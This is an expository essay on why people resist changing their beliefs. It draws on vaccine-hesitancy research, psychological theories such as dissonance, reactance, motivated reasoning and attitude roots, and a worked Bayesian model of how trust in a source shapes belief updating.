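# Persuasion and resistance to belief change: does being right matter less than understanding why people resist?

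## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Persuasion changes another person's belief or attitude through communication, without force or payment. Many writers now argue that being right helps a persuader rather little, and that a persuader should first find out why people resist. The science journalist David McRaney argues in *How Minds Change*, a popular book from 2022, that even people who seem out of reach can change "once you understand the nature of resistance".

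Doctors can be right about vaccines and still fail to persuade parents. *When parents won't vaccinate their children* (Berry, Henry and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 26 general practitioners and nurses, nearly all of them in two parts of New South Wales, Australia, with low vaccine coverage. One doctor described parents who begin by saying "I know about the science behind it, I've read everything" and then announce that nothing will change their minds. Other interviewees called such visits pointless and described themselves as giving up.

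But in the same article, Berry and colleagues cite earlier research on parents who had refused vaccines and later reversed the decision. Those parents named information or reassurance from a health professional as the main reason. Doctors remember the visits that went badly, and they may never learn whether a parent reconsidered afterward.

In CIDRAP News' *How physicians are rethinking vaccine conversations in an age of doubt*, Pittsburgh doctor Jonathan Weinkle says that "Data doesn't change minds". The article also describes a study that followed more than 1.1 million people in England. Of those who at first hesitated over the COVID-19 vaccine, 65% later took at least one dose. Worries about side effects and effectiveness were most likely to fade, while people who distrusted the vaccine's developers tended to stay reluctant. Information, easier access or the passage of time could each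 explain the change, so the study does not refute Weinkle. But it suggests that a single refusal is poor evidence of whether facts can change someone's mind over a year.

### Two parts and three versions

The claim has two parts. The first is that being correct is not enough to persuade other people. The second is that persuaders succeed when they work out why a particular listener resists and act on what they learn.

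Taken literally, the idea about truth is hard to deny, because listeners cannot see truth directly. They see reasons, figures, the speaker's manner and whatever they can check. Truth can help a persuader only through these, since a true claim usually has better evidence behind it and survives checking more often. The open questions are how far evidence moves people and whether the side that is right ends up with better evidence to show.

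The idea about resistance could be correct but of little use, because a listener's motives can be hard to identify. *Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement* (2023) points out that people often lack insight into the motives behind their arguments, and that different motives can produce overlapping arguments. Someone may talk of a secret plot to control the population because they are drawn to conspiracy theories or because they are angry at losing their freedom, so a persuader who hears this argument could misjudge why that person resists.

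People who make the claim also mean things of very different strength by it:

- On the weak version, being right is not enough.
- On the middle version, understanding resistance adds a great deal to what evidence achieves.
- On the strong version, evidence hardly matters, and nearly all the work lies in dealing with resistance.

Writers shift between these versions. Weinkle's remark about data is the strong one. The review *Why Facts Are Not Enough* has the weak version as its title but argues for the middle one. It reports that simply giving evidence to creationists, climate sceptics and opponents of vaccines has had limited success, and concludes that communicators need to attend to underlying motives such as ideology, fear and loyalty to a group.

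### The information deficit view

The opposing view is that people disagree with experts because they lack facts, and that supplying the facts will change their minds. Its critics named it the deficit model, and few scholars now defend it by that name, but it persists in practice. In *Childhood vaccinations*, an Italian survey from 2016, 861 of 880 paediatricians said that they respond to a parent's refusal by providing information about vaccines and the risks of disease. McRaney's explanation for this habit is that people rarely notice that they are interpreting what they see, so they assume that anyone with the same facts would agree with them, and that anyone who disagrees must have missed something.

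The US National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) criticises the model in a section headed "The simple—and false—model of science communication". Its objections are that the science on a question is seldom completely settled, that people usually receive it through media and organisations with purposes of their own, that a message written for one audience may not suit another, and that people base decisions on values as well as facts. The last objection is the most fundamental, because a person may understand the science perfectly, weigh it, and still choose differently without any deficit of knowledge.

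Surveys give the model limited support. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, analysed answers from 149,014 people in 144 countries. In every country except Morocco, people who knew more about science viewed it more favourably, but the link was weak. After adjustment for age, income, education and other differences, a person one standard deviation higher in science literacy scored only 0.158 standard deviations higher in attitude (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). The literacy measure was also crude, with three questions, one of which asked whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine. A survey taken at a single time cannot show whether knowing more about science makes people view it more favourably or whether viewing it favourably leads them to learn more.

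Scholars still disagree about how much of the model to keep. In *Political polarization of trust in science*, Hyde (2026) agrees with the model's critics that political bias causes distrust of science, citing research in which highly educated conservatives distrusted climate science more than less educated ones did. But Hyde thinks a kind of ignorance makes people susceptible to that bias. For instance, people who do not know how science works can take a paper's retraction as proof of corruption. Hyde therefore argues that schools should teach the methods of science and their limits as well as its results. Hyde concedes that there is little evidence yet for this account of how ignorance contributes to distrust.

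### An argument still in progress

On 21 November 2026 the journalist Girish Gupta published *Being right is not a strategy*, a talk given to technical researchers at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, California. Gupta (2026) describes a decade of investigative reporting, which included linking a paramilitary massacre in Colombia to a large company and obtaining the Venezuelan government's own spreadsheet of election results, which differed from the announced results. The stories ran on front pages and, by Gupta's account, nothing changed. Gupta advises starting from what listeners already care about, telling stories, showing fear where one feels it, and leaving the caveats for the appendix.

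Gupta explicitly takes the weak position that facts matter, "but they're not enough". The closing line, that a decade of "giving the world facts" "changed nothing", is much closer to the strong version, which the evidence doesn't support. Readers may have believed every word of the Venezuelan story, since a government can ignore an exposed count even when every reader believes the exposure. Politics failed to change, but politics depends on much besides belief. Gupta also came to worry about AI because colleagues "talked me into understanding what was happening", which sounds at least partly like a case of explanation working.

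In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2022) argues the contrary position. He concludes from a series of randomised experiments that nearly everyone moves a little in the direction of the information they receive, and that supporters of opposing parties shift by similar amounts. He finds the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct, "rare to nonexistent". These findings directly challenge the strong version of the claim, but they do not answer the weak one, because small parallel shifts leave the two sides about as far apart as before.

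### Beliefs, attitudes and values

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A belief is what a person takes to be true, and *From beliefs to behavior* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) treats it as a judgement of probability, such as how likely a vaccine is to cause fever. An attitude is an evaluation on a scale from good to bad, such as being for or against a vaccine mandate. Values are more general than either. Schwartz (2022) describes them as desirable, emotionally charged goals that serve as standards for judging many different actions. Freedom and the safety of one's family are examples.

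The same belief can support opposite attitudes. Lee and Albarracín discuss a condominium that everyone agrees is quiet. Someone who wants nightlife sees the quiet as a drawback, while someone who wants a restful week sees it as an advantage. Proving to the first person that the condominium is quiet changes a belief but may make that person like the place less.

The gap appears in vaccine research. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) report experiments run with 10,600 people in the summer of 2021. Some participants saw a false claim about vaccines, some saw the false claim followed by a fact-check, and a control group saw neither. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, or about 5 points on a 0–100 scale, but had no detectable effect on attitudes to vaccines or willingness to take one. Whether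 these results suggest that facts work therefore depends on whether one looks at beliefs or willingness.

In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Deep canvassing, street epistemology, and other tools of persuasion* (2023), McRaney says persuaders need to know whether they are trying to change a belief or an attitude. "The President is a bad president" sounds like a belief, but it expresses an attitude, so when a speaker attacks one supporting fact, the listener can fall back on another.

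Doctors seem to expect arguments based on values to be harder to rebut than mistaken beliefs. In *Difficulties faced by physicians from four European countries in rebutting antivaccination arguments*, Holford, Schmid and colleagues (2024) asked 2,718 physicians to rate how hard they would find it to rebut 33 arguments against vaccination. The physicians rated mistaken ideas about risk, which are beliefs, as easiest to rebut, and arguments from religion and personal freedom, which rest on values, as hardest. The ratings record the difficulty doctors expected, and the study did not test whether rebuttals changed patients' minds.

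### Four predictions

The weak version of the claim is nearly impossible to refute, because it would be false only if everyone changed their minds on seeing the evidence. Experiments can test the stronger versions. If evidence hardly matters, then evidence alone should fail to persuade, and better evidence should not make a true case more persuasive. If understanding resistance adds a great deal, then making the listener feel less threatened and fitting the message to the person should make persuasion more effective.

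| Prediction | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence alone fails or backfires | People who see evidence against their view end up where the control group is, or further from the evidence | They move towards the evidence, including those who most opposed it |
| 2. Lowering threat to the listener persuades where argument alone does not | Listening without judgement, plus an argument, moves people, and the same argument alone does not | The argument alone does as well, or neither moves anyone |
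| 3. A message fitted to the listener beats a general one | People move more after a message chosen for them than after the best single message for everybody | The two do equally well |
| 4. A true case persuades no better than a false one | Equally skilled advocates of true and false claims move people equally far | The advocates of the true claims move people further |

Either prediction 1 or prediction 4 could be true without the other. Evidence might change people's minds a great deal, yet true and false cases might persuade equally well if a skilled advocate could always find or invent equally convincing evidence for a false case.

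Other differences can distort each comparison. A ten-minute conversation contains more information than a leaflet, so if the conversation persuades more people, listening may not be the reason. A fitted message may beat a general one only because the general one was poorly chosen. Porter and colleagues found that true corrections moved beliefs further than misinformation did, by 0.16 points against 0.09, but the writers' skill and the audience's familiarity with the claims may explain part of the difference. Professional fact-checkers wrote the corrections, while the false items were whatever happened to be circulating, and about half of the control group already agreed with one of them.

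McRaney holds that all persuasion is self-persuasion and that nobody can change the mind of a person who does not want to change it. If everyone who changes their mind is counted as having wanted to, no result could disprove the claim. To test it, researchers must measure listeners' resistance beforehand or randomly assign some listeners to a treatment meant to reduce it.

### How researchers measure persuasion

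The simplest way to measure belief change is to have people rate their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. If a woman is 70% confident that a vaccine is dangerous and reports 58% after reading a leaflet, her belief has moved 12 points. Researchers usually report averages, but the same average can result from very different patterns. The average shift is 6 points whether ten people each drop 6 points or one person drops 60 and the other nine don't move.

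Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the average score is 54 among people who read the leaflet and 60 among people who didn't, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 6 divided by 20, or 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The same 6-point difference would give a d of 0.6 if the standard deviation were 10, so a large d does not always mean that people's beliefs changed much.

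Neither number means much without a control group, a set of similar people who do not get the treatment. The Group Health Research Institute's *New way to tackle vaccine hesitancy tested, found wanting* (2015) announced the first randomised trial of an attempt to reduce parents' hesitancy by working directly with their doctors. InSight+ (2015) gives the figures. The trial covered 56 clinics and 347 mothers of newborns, and doctors at some clinics attended a 45-minute communication workshop. Six months later, hesitancy had fallen from 9.8% to 7.5% among mothers at those clinics and from 12.6% to 8.0% among mothers at the clinics with no workshop. The drop without the workshop was twice as large in percentage points, so the trial gives no reason to credit the workshop with the decline.

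An experiment can miss an effect that exists. In the ten-country experiment, Porter and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on vaccine attitudes as small as 0.055 standard deviations, but they had that chance of detecting an effect on willingness to take a vaccine only if it was at least 0.27. They could easily have missed a real but smaller effect on willingness.

Finally, researchers may go back to the same people weeks later, because a lasting shift matters more than a brief one. If a message moves people 10 points on the day and they still differ from the control group by 4 points two weeks later, 40% of the effect has remained. Porter and colleagues recontacted participants in seven of their ten countries after two weeks and found that 39% of the gain in accuracy remained. The estimate was imprecise. If the gain had disappeared, chance alone would produce a remnant that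 large about six times in a hundred.

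## Why people resist changing their beliefs: the psychological explanations

A doctor gives a father a leaflet about the measles vaccine. He reads it and says he still doesn't want it for his son. Psychologists have several explanations for his refusal, and each implies different advice for the doctor. The explanations also differ widely on how much influence evidence can have.

### The discomfort of having been wrong

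The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger set out in a 1957 book. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, describe dissonance as an unpleasant state that arises when people hold inconsistent thoughts and that they then try to relieve. If the father has refused vaccines for years, "I am a careful parent" conflicts with "I have left my son unprotected". He can remove the conflict by admitting the mistake or by deciding that the leaflet is wrong, and the second is easier. The more he has staked on his old view, the harder it is to admit the mistake. A doctor who accepts this theory should make the admission easier, for instance by saying that the father's worry was reasonable given what he had heard.

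The famous illustration comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group near Chicago whose leader predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. They reported that when the prophecy failed, the believers held their belief more firmly and sought converts for the first time. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to show that this account is largely false. The group had sought converts well before the date, and afterwards the leader recanted and the group dissolved. Riecken had also posed as a spiritual authority inside the group and later admitted having "precipitated" its climactic events. Studies of other groups after failed prophecies, including a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, mostly found less conviction or less recruiting.

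The theory doesn't depend on one case, because most of its support comes from experiments. In the most common kind, participants write an essay against their own view. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will move their attitude towards the essay to ease their discomfort, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. A 1983 experiment of this kind found a very large effect (d = 2.40), but with only ten people in each group. Vaidis and colleagues repeated it with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. People who wrote against their view ended up more favourable to the position they had argued for than people who wrote on a neutral topic. But stressing their freedom to refuse made no significant difference, contrary to the theory's core prediction.

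Defenders of the theory dispute this reading. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reposted column co-written by the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones, objects that even participants in the low-choice group felt moderately free, so they too should have changed. The column also cites a 1975 study in which Christians who believed an article denying Jesus's divinity afterwards professed a stronger belief in his divinity. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies found even higher ratings of freedom in their low-choice groups and still counted as support for the theory. They don't claim to have disproved the theory, but they worry that it allows so many ways of relieving discomfort, such as deciding that the issue is trivial, that almost any result can fit it.

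People shifted their views when they wrote the opposing arguments themselves, and this is the finding that held up and is useful to a persuader. Dissonance might explain the shift, but a simpler explanation is that writing arguments for a position, such as higher tuition fees, also makes students spend time thinking about them.

### Threats to self-image and to freedom

Claude Steele, who developed self-affirmation theory in the 1980s, thought that inconsistency troubles people mainly because it makes them look foolish or bad to themselves. They protect a general sense of being decent and competent, so a boost in one area can make up for a blow in another. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Steele applied this to persuasion in 2000. They had some people write about a personal quality or value they cared about before reading evidence against their position, and these people judged the evidence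 less defensively than the others did.

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, draw on this work to list three ways in which giving in can hurt. Listeners have to admit an error. They may also have to give up an attitude that supported their self-esteem, such as pride in a political party. And they may have to see themselves as easy to manipulate, which people dislike. Condemning the listener makes all three worse. Kalla and Broockman's example is Hillary Clinton's 2016 remark that many Trump supporters belonged in a "basket of deplorables", which the Trump campaign repeated in its own advertisements.

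In laboratory studies, affirmation makes people more open to opposing evidence, but in the essay experiments it makes them change their attitudes less. Steele's theory can explain both results, because a person who feels secure doesn't need to dismiss opposing evidence or bring an attitude into line with an awkward essay. The evidence from the essay experiments is thin, however. Sleegers and colleagues counted an average of about 13 people per group in one of Steele and Thomas Liu's 1983 experiments and six in another.

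Campaigns cannot ask television viewers to write a reflective essay first. Kalla and Broockman propose listening without judgement instead, reasoning that people who feel respected have less to defend. This reasoning underlies prediction 2, that lowering threat persuades people when argument alone does not. Their experiments on doorstep conversations support the practice, but they acknowledge that the experiments cannot isolate the mechanism.

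Reactance, which Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the urge to regain a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. People who feel it may reject the advice, do the opposite, or think worse of the adviser. The quality of the evidence hardly matters, because they are reacting to the pressure. In a 1976 experiment, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put signs in university toilets, and a stern ban on graffiti signed by a senior official drew more graffiti than a polite request did.

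A father who reacts this way needs to hear that the decision is his. He may also be more receptive to a story than to an argument. Kalla and Broockman report research in which people saw arguments as attempts to persuade them and stories mainly as entertainment. Arguments are also easier to rebut than stories. Someone told that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they will still compete for jobs, but can't as easily dispute what happened to a particular family.

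Reactance does not explain vaccine refusal everywhere. *Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement* cites a correlation between reactance and anti-vaccination attitudes of 0.33 in the UK but 0.09 in Japan. Holford and colleagues note that conspiracist thinking, by contrast, predicted hesitancy strongly and consistently across 24 countries.

### Wanting a particular conclusion

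The father may want the leaflet to be wrong, perhaps because he dreads the needle or has a second child to think about. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda argued that motives work through the mental strategies people use to search their memories and judge evidence. People who want to be accurate choose the strategies that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer choose those most likely to produce it. In an earlier experiment, Kunda had people read an article on the health risks of caffeine for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, whom the risk didn't affect, heavy and light coffee drinkers did not differ in this way.

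Kunda also argued that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct "seemingly reasonable justifications" for it, a limit that popular accounts often omit. A coffee drinker can tell herself that one article proves little, but ten good articles make that harder. Kunda's theory therefore fits the weak version of the claim and counts against the strong one. Under this theory, a persuader can increase the listener's wish to be accurate and address the particular justifications the listener is relying on.

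Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studied how people are motivated by the wish to stay in good standing with their own group. Some factual questions, such as whether humans are heating the planet, have become signs of political membership. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* lays out Kahan's model, in which people unconsciously give evidence more or less weight depending on how it fits their political outlook. Kahan calls the wider process identity-protective cognition. It can benefit individual voters, because one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but they could lose friends or a job by holding an opinion their group rejects.

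People can resist unwelcome facts without denying them. Troy Campbell, a researcher quoted by PsyPost, found that they often "say the facts are less relevant". Careful thinking does not necessarily help. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan writes that people's goals can steer slow, deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists sometimes reason this way too.

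Researchers disagree about how far intelligence makes the problem worse. In a 2013 study, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results to interpret. When the table concerned a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better than others. When the same kind of table concerned a gun ban, they disagreed along party lines more sharply than people who were less good with numbers. *Bayesian or biased?*, a later study of political beliefs, compared people's final beliefs with those an unbiased reasoner would have reached. It found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias, and more analytic people came closer to the unbiased standard. The studies used different designs, so their results don't flatly contradict each other, but the later result makes it hard to claim as a general rule that intelligent people use their ability to deceive themselves.

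If Kahan is right, the persuader should present the fact so that accepting it doesn't seem disloyal to the listener's group, for example by having a member of that group deliver it.

McRaney calls the fear of shame and ostracism the strongest motive for refusing to change beliefs, and quotes the sociologist Brooke Harrington's claim that "social death is more frightening than physical death". Nobody measured whether that claim is true, but the fear of being rejected by a group is still different from the fear of losing an identity. If the father only fears his friends' reaction, he could vaccinate his son and say nothing. A persuader could help by promising confidentiality or by introducing him to parents who changed their minds and kept their friends.

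The flying-saucer group is weak evidence against McRaney's ranking. Its members were close to one another and faced public ridicule, and one lost a job over the belief, yet they soon gave up the prophecy. But Kelly notes that some of them stayed in the wider circle of UFO believers, so they may have kept most of their social life after giving it up.

### Not weighing the argument at all

All these accounts depend on the father having engaged with the leaflet, and he may only have skimmed it. In the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, people examine an argument closely only if they are both motivated (the issue matters to them) and able (they have enough time, knowledge and freedom from distraction). They then take the "central route", and the strength of the arguments determines whether they are persuaded. Otherwise they take the "peripheral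 route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or likeability, or the number of arguments.

In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman played students a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination. Some students believed the exam might begin the following year and so affect them, while others believed it was ten years away. The recording contained either strong or weak arguments, and the researchers attributed it either to a national commission on education or to a class at a local high school. Students who thought the exam might affect them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to who had supposedly made them.

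This bears on prediction 4, that a true case persuades no better than a false one. If true cases tend to have stronger arguments, truth should help most with listeners who have the time and motivation to examine them, and least with people scrolling past. The doctor should explain why the matter concerns this child now, in language the father can follow. Petty and Cacioppo also held that attitudes formed through the central route last longer.

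The model's weakness is its flexibility. The same feature of a message, such as an expert speaker, can act as a shortcut, as a reason in itself, or as a signal that the message deserves attention. Researchers who do not specify in advance which role the feature plays can explain nearly any result afterwards.

### Objections that stand in for other objections

A father might say that a vaccine hasn't had enough testing when he is really afraid of needles. In 2017 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding called the stated position a surface attitude and what underlies it an attitude root. A summary of their paper by James R. Martin, a retired University of South Florida professor, lists six kinds of root: worldviews, conspiracist thinking, vested interests, the wish to express a personal identity, the needs of a social identity, and fears and phobias. Hornsey and Fielding argue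 that a surface attitude survives contrary evidence because the evidence doesn't address the root.

Their remedy is "jiu jitsu persuasion", named after the martial art that uses an opponent's own strength. The persuader identifies the root of the resistance and offers a message that agrees with it. If someone distrusts climate science because it seems to call for regulation, the persuader talks about green jobs. If someone fears needles, the persuader points out that a vaccine can spare them the many injections they might need if they fell ill. This is the theory behind prediction 3, that a message fitted to the listener works better than a general one.

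In Martin's summary, Hornsey and Fielding accept that evidence-based messages work for most people, and they reserve their method for those who have already formed an attitude against the science. *The psychology of science rejection* (2025), a review of the attitude roots model, likewise presents the model as a supplement to the idea that people lack information.

The root of a person's resistance is hard to identify. *Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement* tested whether it can be inferred from the arguments the person agrees with. The researchers sorted arguments into 11 roots, a longer list than Hornsey and Fielding's, and asked 1,250 people in the UK how far they agreed with each. If arguments reveal roots, people who accept one argument based on fear should accept other fear-based arguments more readily than religious ones. This mostly did not happen. People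 who opposed vaccination tended to agree with every kind of argument against it, and statistical models with 11 or even seven separate roots did not fit the data.

Questions about personality and outlook were better at identifying the roots of vaccine opposition than questions about which arguments people agreed with. Among 590 of the participants, the study found four kinds of vaccine opponent: those who distrusted scientific evidence in general, those who were socially conservative, those who were strongly attached to free markets, and those with no distinguishing trait. So a doctor probably can't infer the root of a patient's opposition from the arguments the patient agrees with. The reasons a patient volunteers may reveal more, but the study did not collect them. It also measured each participant only once, so it can't show that these roots cause the opposition.

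Knowing about attitude roots does not necessarily make someone a better persuader. In *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, Holford, Anderson and colleagues taught health workers an interview method based partly on attitude roots. In their first study, 61 trainees received an hour of training in either this method or ordinary communication. Confidence rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The study measured what trainees felt able to do, not whether their patients changed. AlphaGalileo's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* describes five failed attempts to raise conservatives' trust in scientists, some using messages matched to conservative values. *What's next for the psychology of science rejection?* (2026) criticizes much of the research in this field for only describing who rejects science.

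### Why persuaders misjudge their listeners

Persuaders can also get things wrong. McRaney's explanation for why people keep supplying facts draws on naive realism, which Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described in 1996. They wrote that people assume they see the world as it is, that other reasonable people with the same information will agree with them, and that anyone who doesn't must be uninformed, lazy or irrational, or biased by ideology or self-interest. So when facts don't change the listener's mind, the persuader concludes that something is wrong with the listener. McRaney points out that the other side also expects its own facts to work on the persuader.

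Ross and Ward reported an experiment by Elizabeth Newton in which people tapped out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to get about half, but listeners named three songs out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and could not imagine hearing only the knocking, as the listeners did.

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, described a related mistake, which is to underestimate inferential distance, the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and what the speaker is trying to show. He explains that humans evolved in small bands where everyone knew nearly the same things, so speakers still expect one step to be enough. When the gap is ten steps, the conclusion sounds baseless to the listener, and the listener's doubts sound obstinate to the speaker. The evolutionary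 explanation is a conjecture, but such gaps are easy to find. For example, a doctor might tell a parent whose child showed signs of autism soon after a vaccination only that studies have found no link. To see the timing as coincidence, the parent also needs to know that such signs often become noticeable at about the age when children get the vaccine, that unvaccinated children develop them as often, and why a comparison of thousands of children is more reliable than one family's experience.

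The inferential distance explanation shares the deficit model's premise that the listener lacks knowledge. It differs in its advice, which is that the persuader should find out where the listener's knowledge stops and explain from there, one step at a time. This requires understanding the listener, as the middle version of the claim recommends, but the persuader still persuades by explaining.

### Good reasons to resist

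Calling a listener defensive or tribal is uncomfortably close to Ross and Ward's third assumption. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that such diagnoses are usually wrong. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he holds that people are good at deciding whom and what to believe, because gullible people would long ago have suffered at the hands of liars. He calls this capacity open vigilance. People compare a message with what they already believe, ask whether the speaker is competent and means well, and consider the reasons given. If these checks give them no reason to accept the message, they keep their old view. Mercier concludes that people more often reject good information than accept bad information.

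On this view, the father's refusal is ordinary caution. Injecting a healthy child to prevent an illness he has never seen seems like a bad idea, and he cannot check the trials himself. If he also distrusts the manufacturer, he has little reason to change his mind. That would fit the English COVID-19 study, in which distrust of the vaccine's developers outlasted worries about side effects. The doctor's job is then to earn trust and give reasons the father can evaluate. Mercier expects good arguments to work, especially in conversation, where listeners can raise an objection and get an answer. One of Mercier's examples is a logic puzzle that about one person in ten solves alone but most small groups solve, because a member with the right answer can usually convince the rest. This counts against prediction 1, that evidence alone fails, and against prediction 4.

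The obvious objection to Mercier is that millions of people believe absurd things. He answers that many of them don't act on those beliefs. Of the many Americans who said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child abuse ring, one man arrived with a gun, while others left one-star reviews. This answer is weaker for vaccines, because parents do act on false beliefs about them. Vigilance can also protect a false belief very well. Someone raised to trust the wrong people will reject accurate information for reasons that are sensible given that trust.

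### When different theories predict the same behaviour

Most of these theories predict that the father will refuse, so his refusal can't show which one is right. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one proposed cause while holding the others constant.

| What people do | Two explanations that both predict it | A test that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a claim from the other political party | It threatens their group identity; or they have sensible doubts about the source | Keep the source equally credible and vary whether the claim is a badge of either party |
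| Move towards a view after writing in its favour | They are relieving dissonance; or writing made them think of new arguments | Have others read the same arguments without writing them |
| Accept a story after rejecting statistics | The story did not feel like pressure; or it held their attention better | Announce beforehand that the story is meant to persuade |
| Keep their group's belief | Changing would alter who they are; or they fear what friends would say | Ask some people in public and others in complete privacy |

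Motivated reasoning and ordinary learning from a strong prior (a belief the person already held with high confidence) are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Even with no wish for either answer to be true, a father who is 95% sure that vaccines are harmful has reason to doubt a study showing the opposite, just as a physicist has reason to doubt a report of a perpetual motion machine. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that most scholars now agree an experiment must manipulate the motive itself to separate the two, and argues that earlier studies had not done so cleanly. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use the order of information instead. In their first study, people read about real ballot propositions and learned which party had endorsed them, with the timing of the endorsement varied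 at random. Someone who is simply learning should reach the same belief whichever comes first, so if an early endorsement changes how people treat what follows, a motive is probably influencing them.

Sometimes the doctor can ignore the distinction, because several theories support the same approach. Listening respectfully reduces the threat to self-image, avoids provoking reactance, reveals which steps the father lacks and gives him some reason to trust the doctor. In other cases the theories lead to conflicting advice. Petty and Cacioppo's theory implies that the doctor should stress how much is at stake for this particular child, so that the father examines the evidence closely. But according to Steele's theory, the same words may sound like an accusation that he has been a careless parent, and lead him to look for faults in the evidence.

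## Mathematical models of belief updating and opinion change

People sometimes resist a claim without having a motive to. A person with no stake in the answer can hear a true statement from an honest source and barely change their belief. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much their belief should change, and the result depends heavily on how much they trust the source.

The tool is Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so someone who gives 0.90 to "the vaccine is dangerous" holds odds of 0.90 ÷ 0.10, or 9. The rule is:

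odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if it is false)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely whether the vaccine is safe or dangerous has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. Evidence that is three times as likely if the vaccine is safe has a ratio of 1/3. It cuts the odds of danger from 9 to 3, which lowers belief in danger from 0.90 to 0.75.

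The same evidence can shift beliefs by different amounts on a 0–100 scale, depending on where people start. With a likelihood ratio of 1/3, a person at 50 drops 25 points, a person at 90 drops 15 and a person at 99 drops only about 2, although all three interpret the evidence in the same way. So a small shift in a survey doesn't show that the respondent dismissed the evidence.

### A listener who doubts the source

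Suppose the listener at 0.90 hears a health agency announce that the vaccine is safe. She thinks that with probability t the agency is honest, in which case it knows the truth and reports it, and that otherwise it would say "safe" whatever the truth. Let t be 0.8, and consider 1,000 situations that match her probabilities.

| | Agency honest | Agency says "safe" regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine dangerous | 720 | 180 |
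| Vaccine safe | 80 | 20 |

Suppose a woman assigns a probability of 0.90 to a vaccine being dangerous and, independently, 0.8 to the health agency being honest. In 1,000 such situations, the vaccine would be dangerous and the agency honest in 720. If the agency announces that the vaccine is safe, she can rule out those 720, because an honest agency would never call a dangerous vaccine safe. The vaccine is dangerous in 180 of the remaining 280, so her belief that it is dangerous falls from 0.90 to 180/280, or 0.64. The agency is honest in only 80 of the 280, so her trust in it falls from 0.8 to 0.29.

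In general, the chance of hearing "safe" is 1 − t if the vaccine is dangerous and 1 if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − t, so hearing "safe" lowers the odds of danger from 9 to 9(1 − t).

| Trust before (t) | Odds of danger after | Belief in danger after | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

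A listener whose trust in the agency, t, starts at 0.2 hardly changes her mind about the vaccine and loses nearly all of that trust. She has made no error, because given what she believed beforehand, an agency that says "safe" is much more likely to be covering something up than telling the truth. Her belief that the vaccine is unsafe would have fallen below even odds only if her trust had started above 8/9, or about 0.89.

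Repeating the announcement adds no evidence. The agency is certain to say "safe" again in all 280 remaining situations, so the second announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Putting her new trust of 0.29 into the formula and lowering the odds a second time would be a mistake, because her doubts about the vaccine and the agency are now linked. In every remaining situation where the vaccine is dangerous, the agency is dishonest.

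Raising her trust in the agency beforehand would help a great deal. If t had risen from 0.2 to 0.8 before the announcement, her belief that the vaccine is dangerous would have ended at 0.64 instead of 0.88. Under Bayes' rule the order doesn't matter, so the same evidence of honesty would also bring her to 0.64 if it came afterwards. In this model the best evidence would be that the agency had once declared another vaccine dangerous, because a dishonest agency never does that. A second agency would also help if she thinks its honesty is independent of the first's. If she trusts it at 0.8 too, its announcement lowers her belief from 0.64 to 0.26. If she thinks the two are colluding, it changes nothing.

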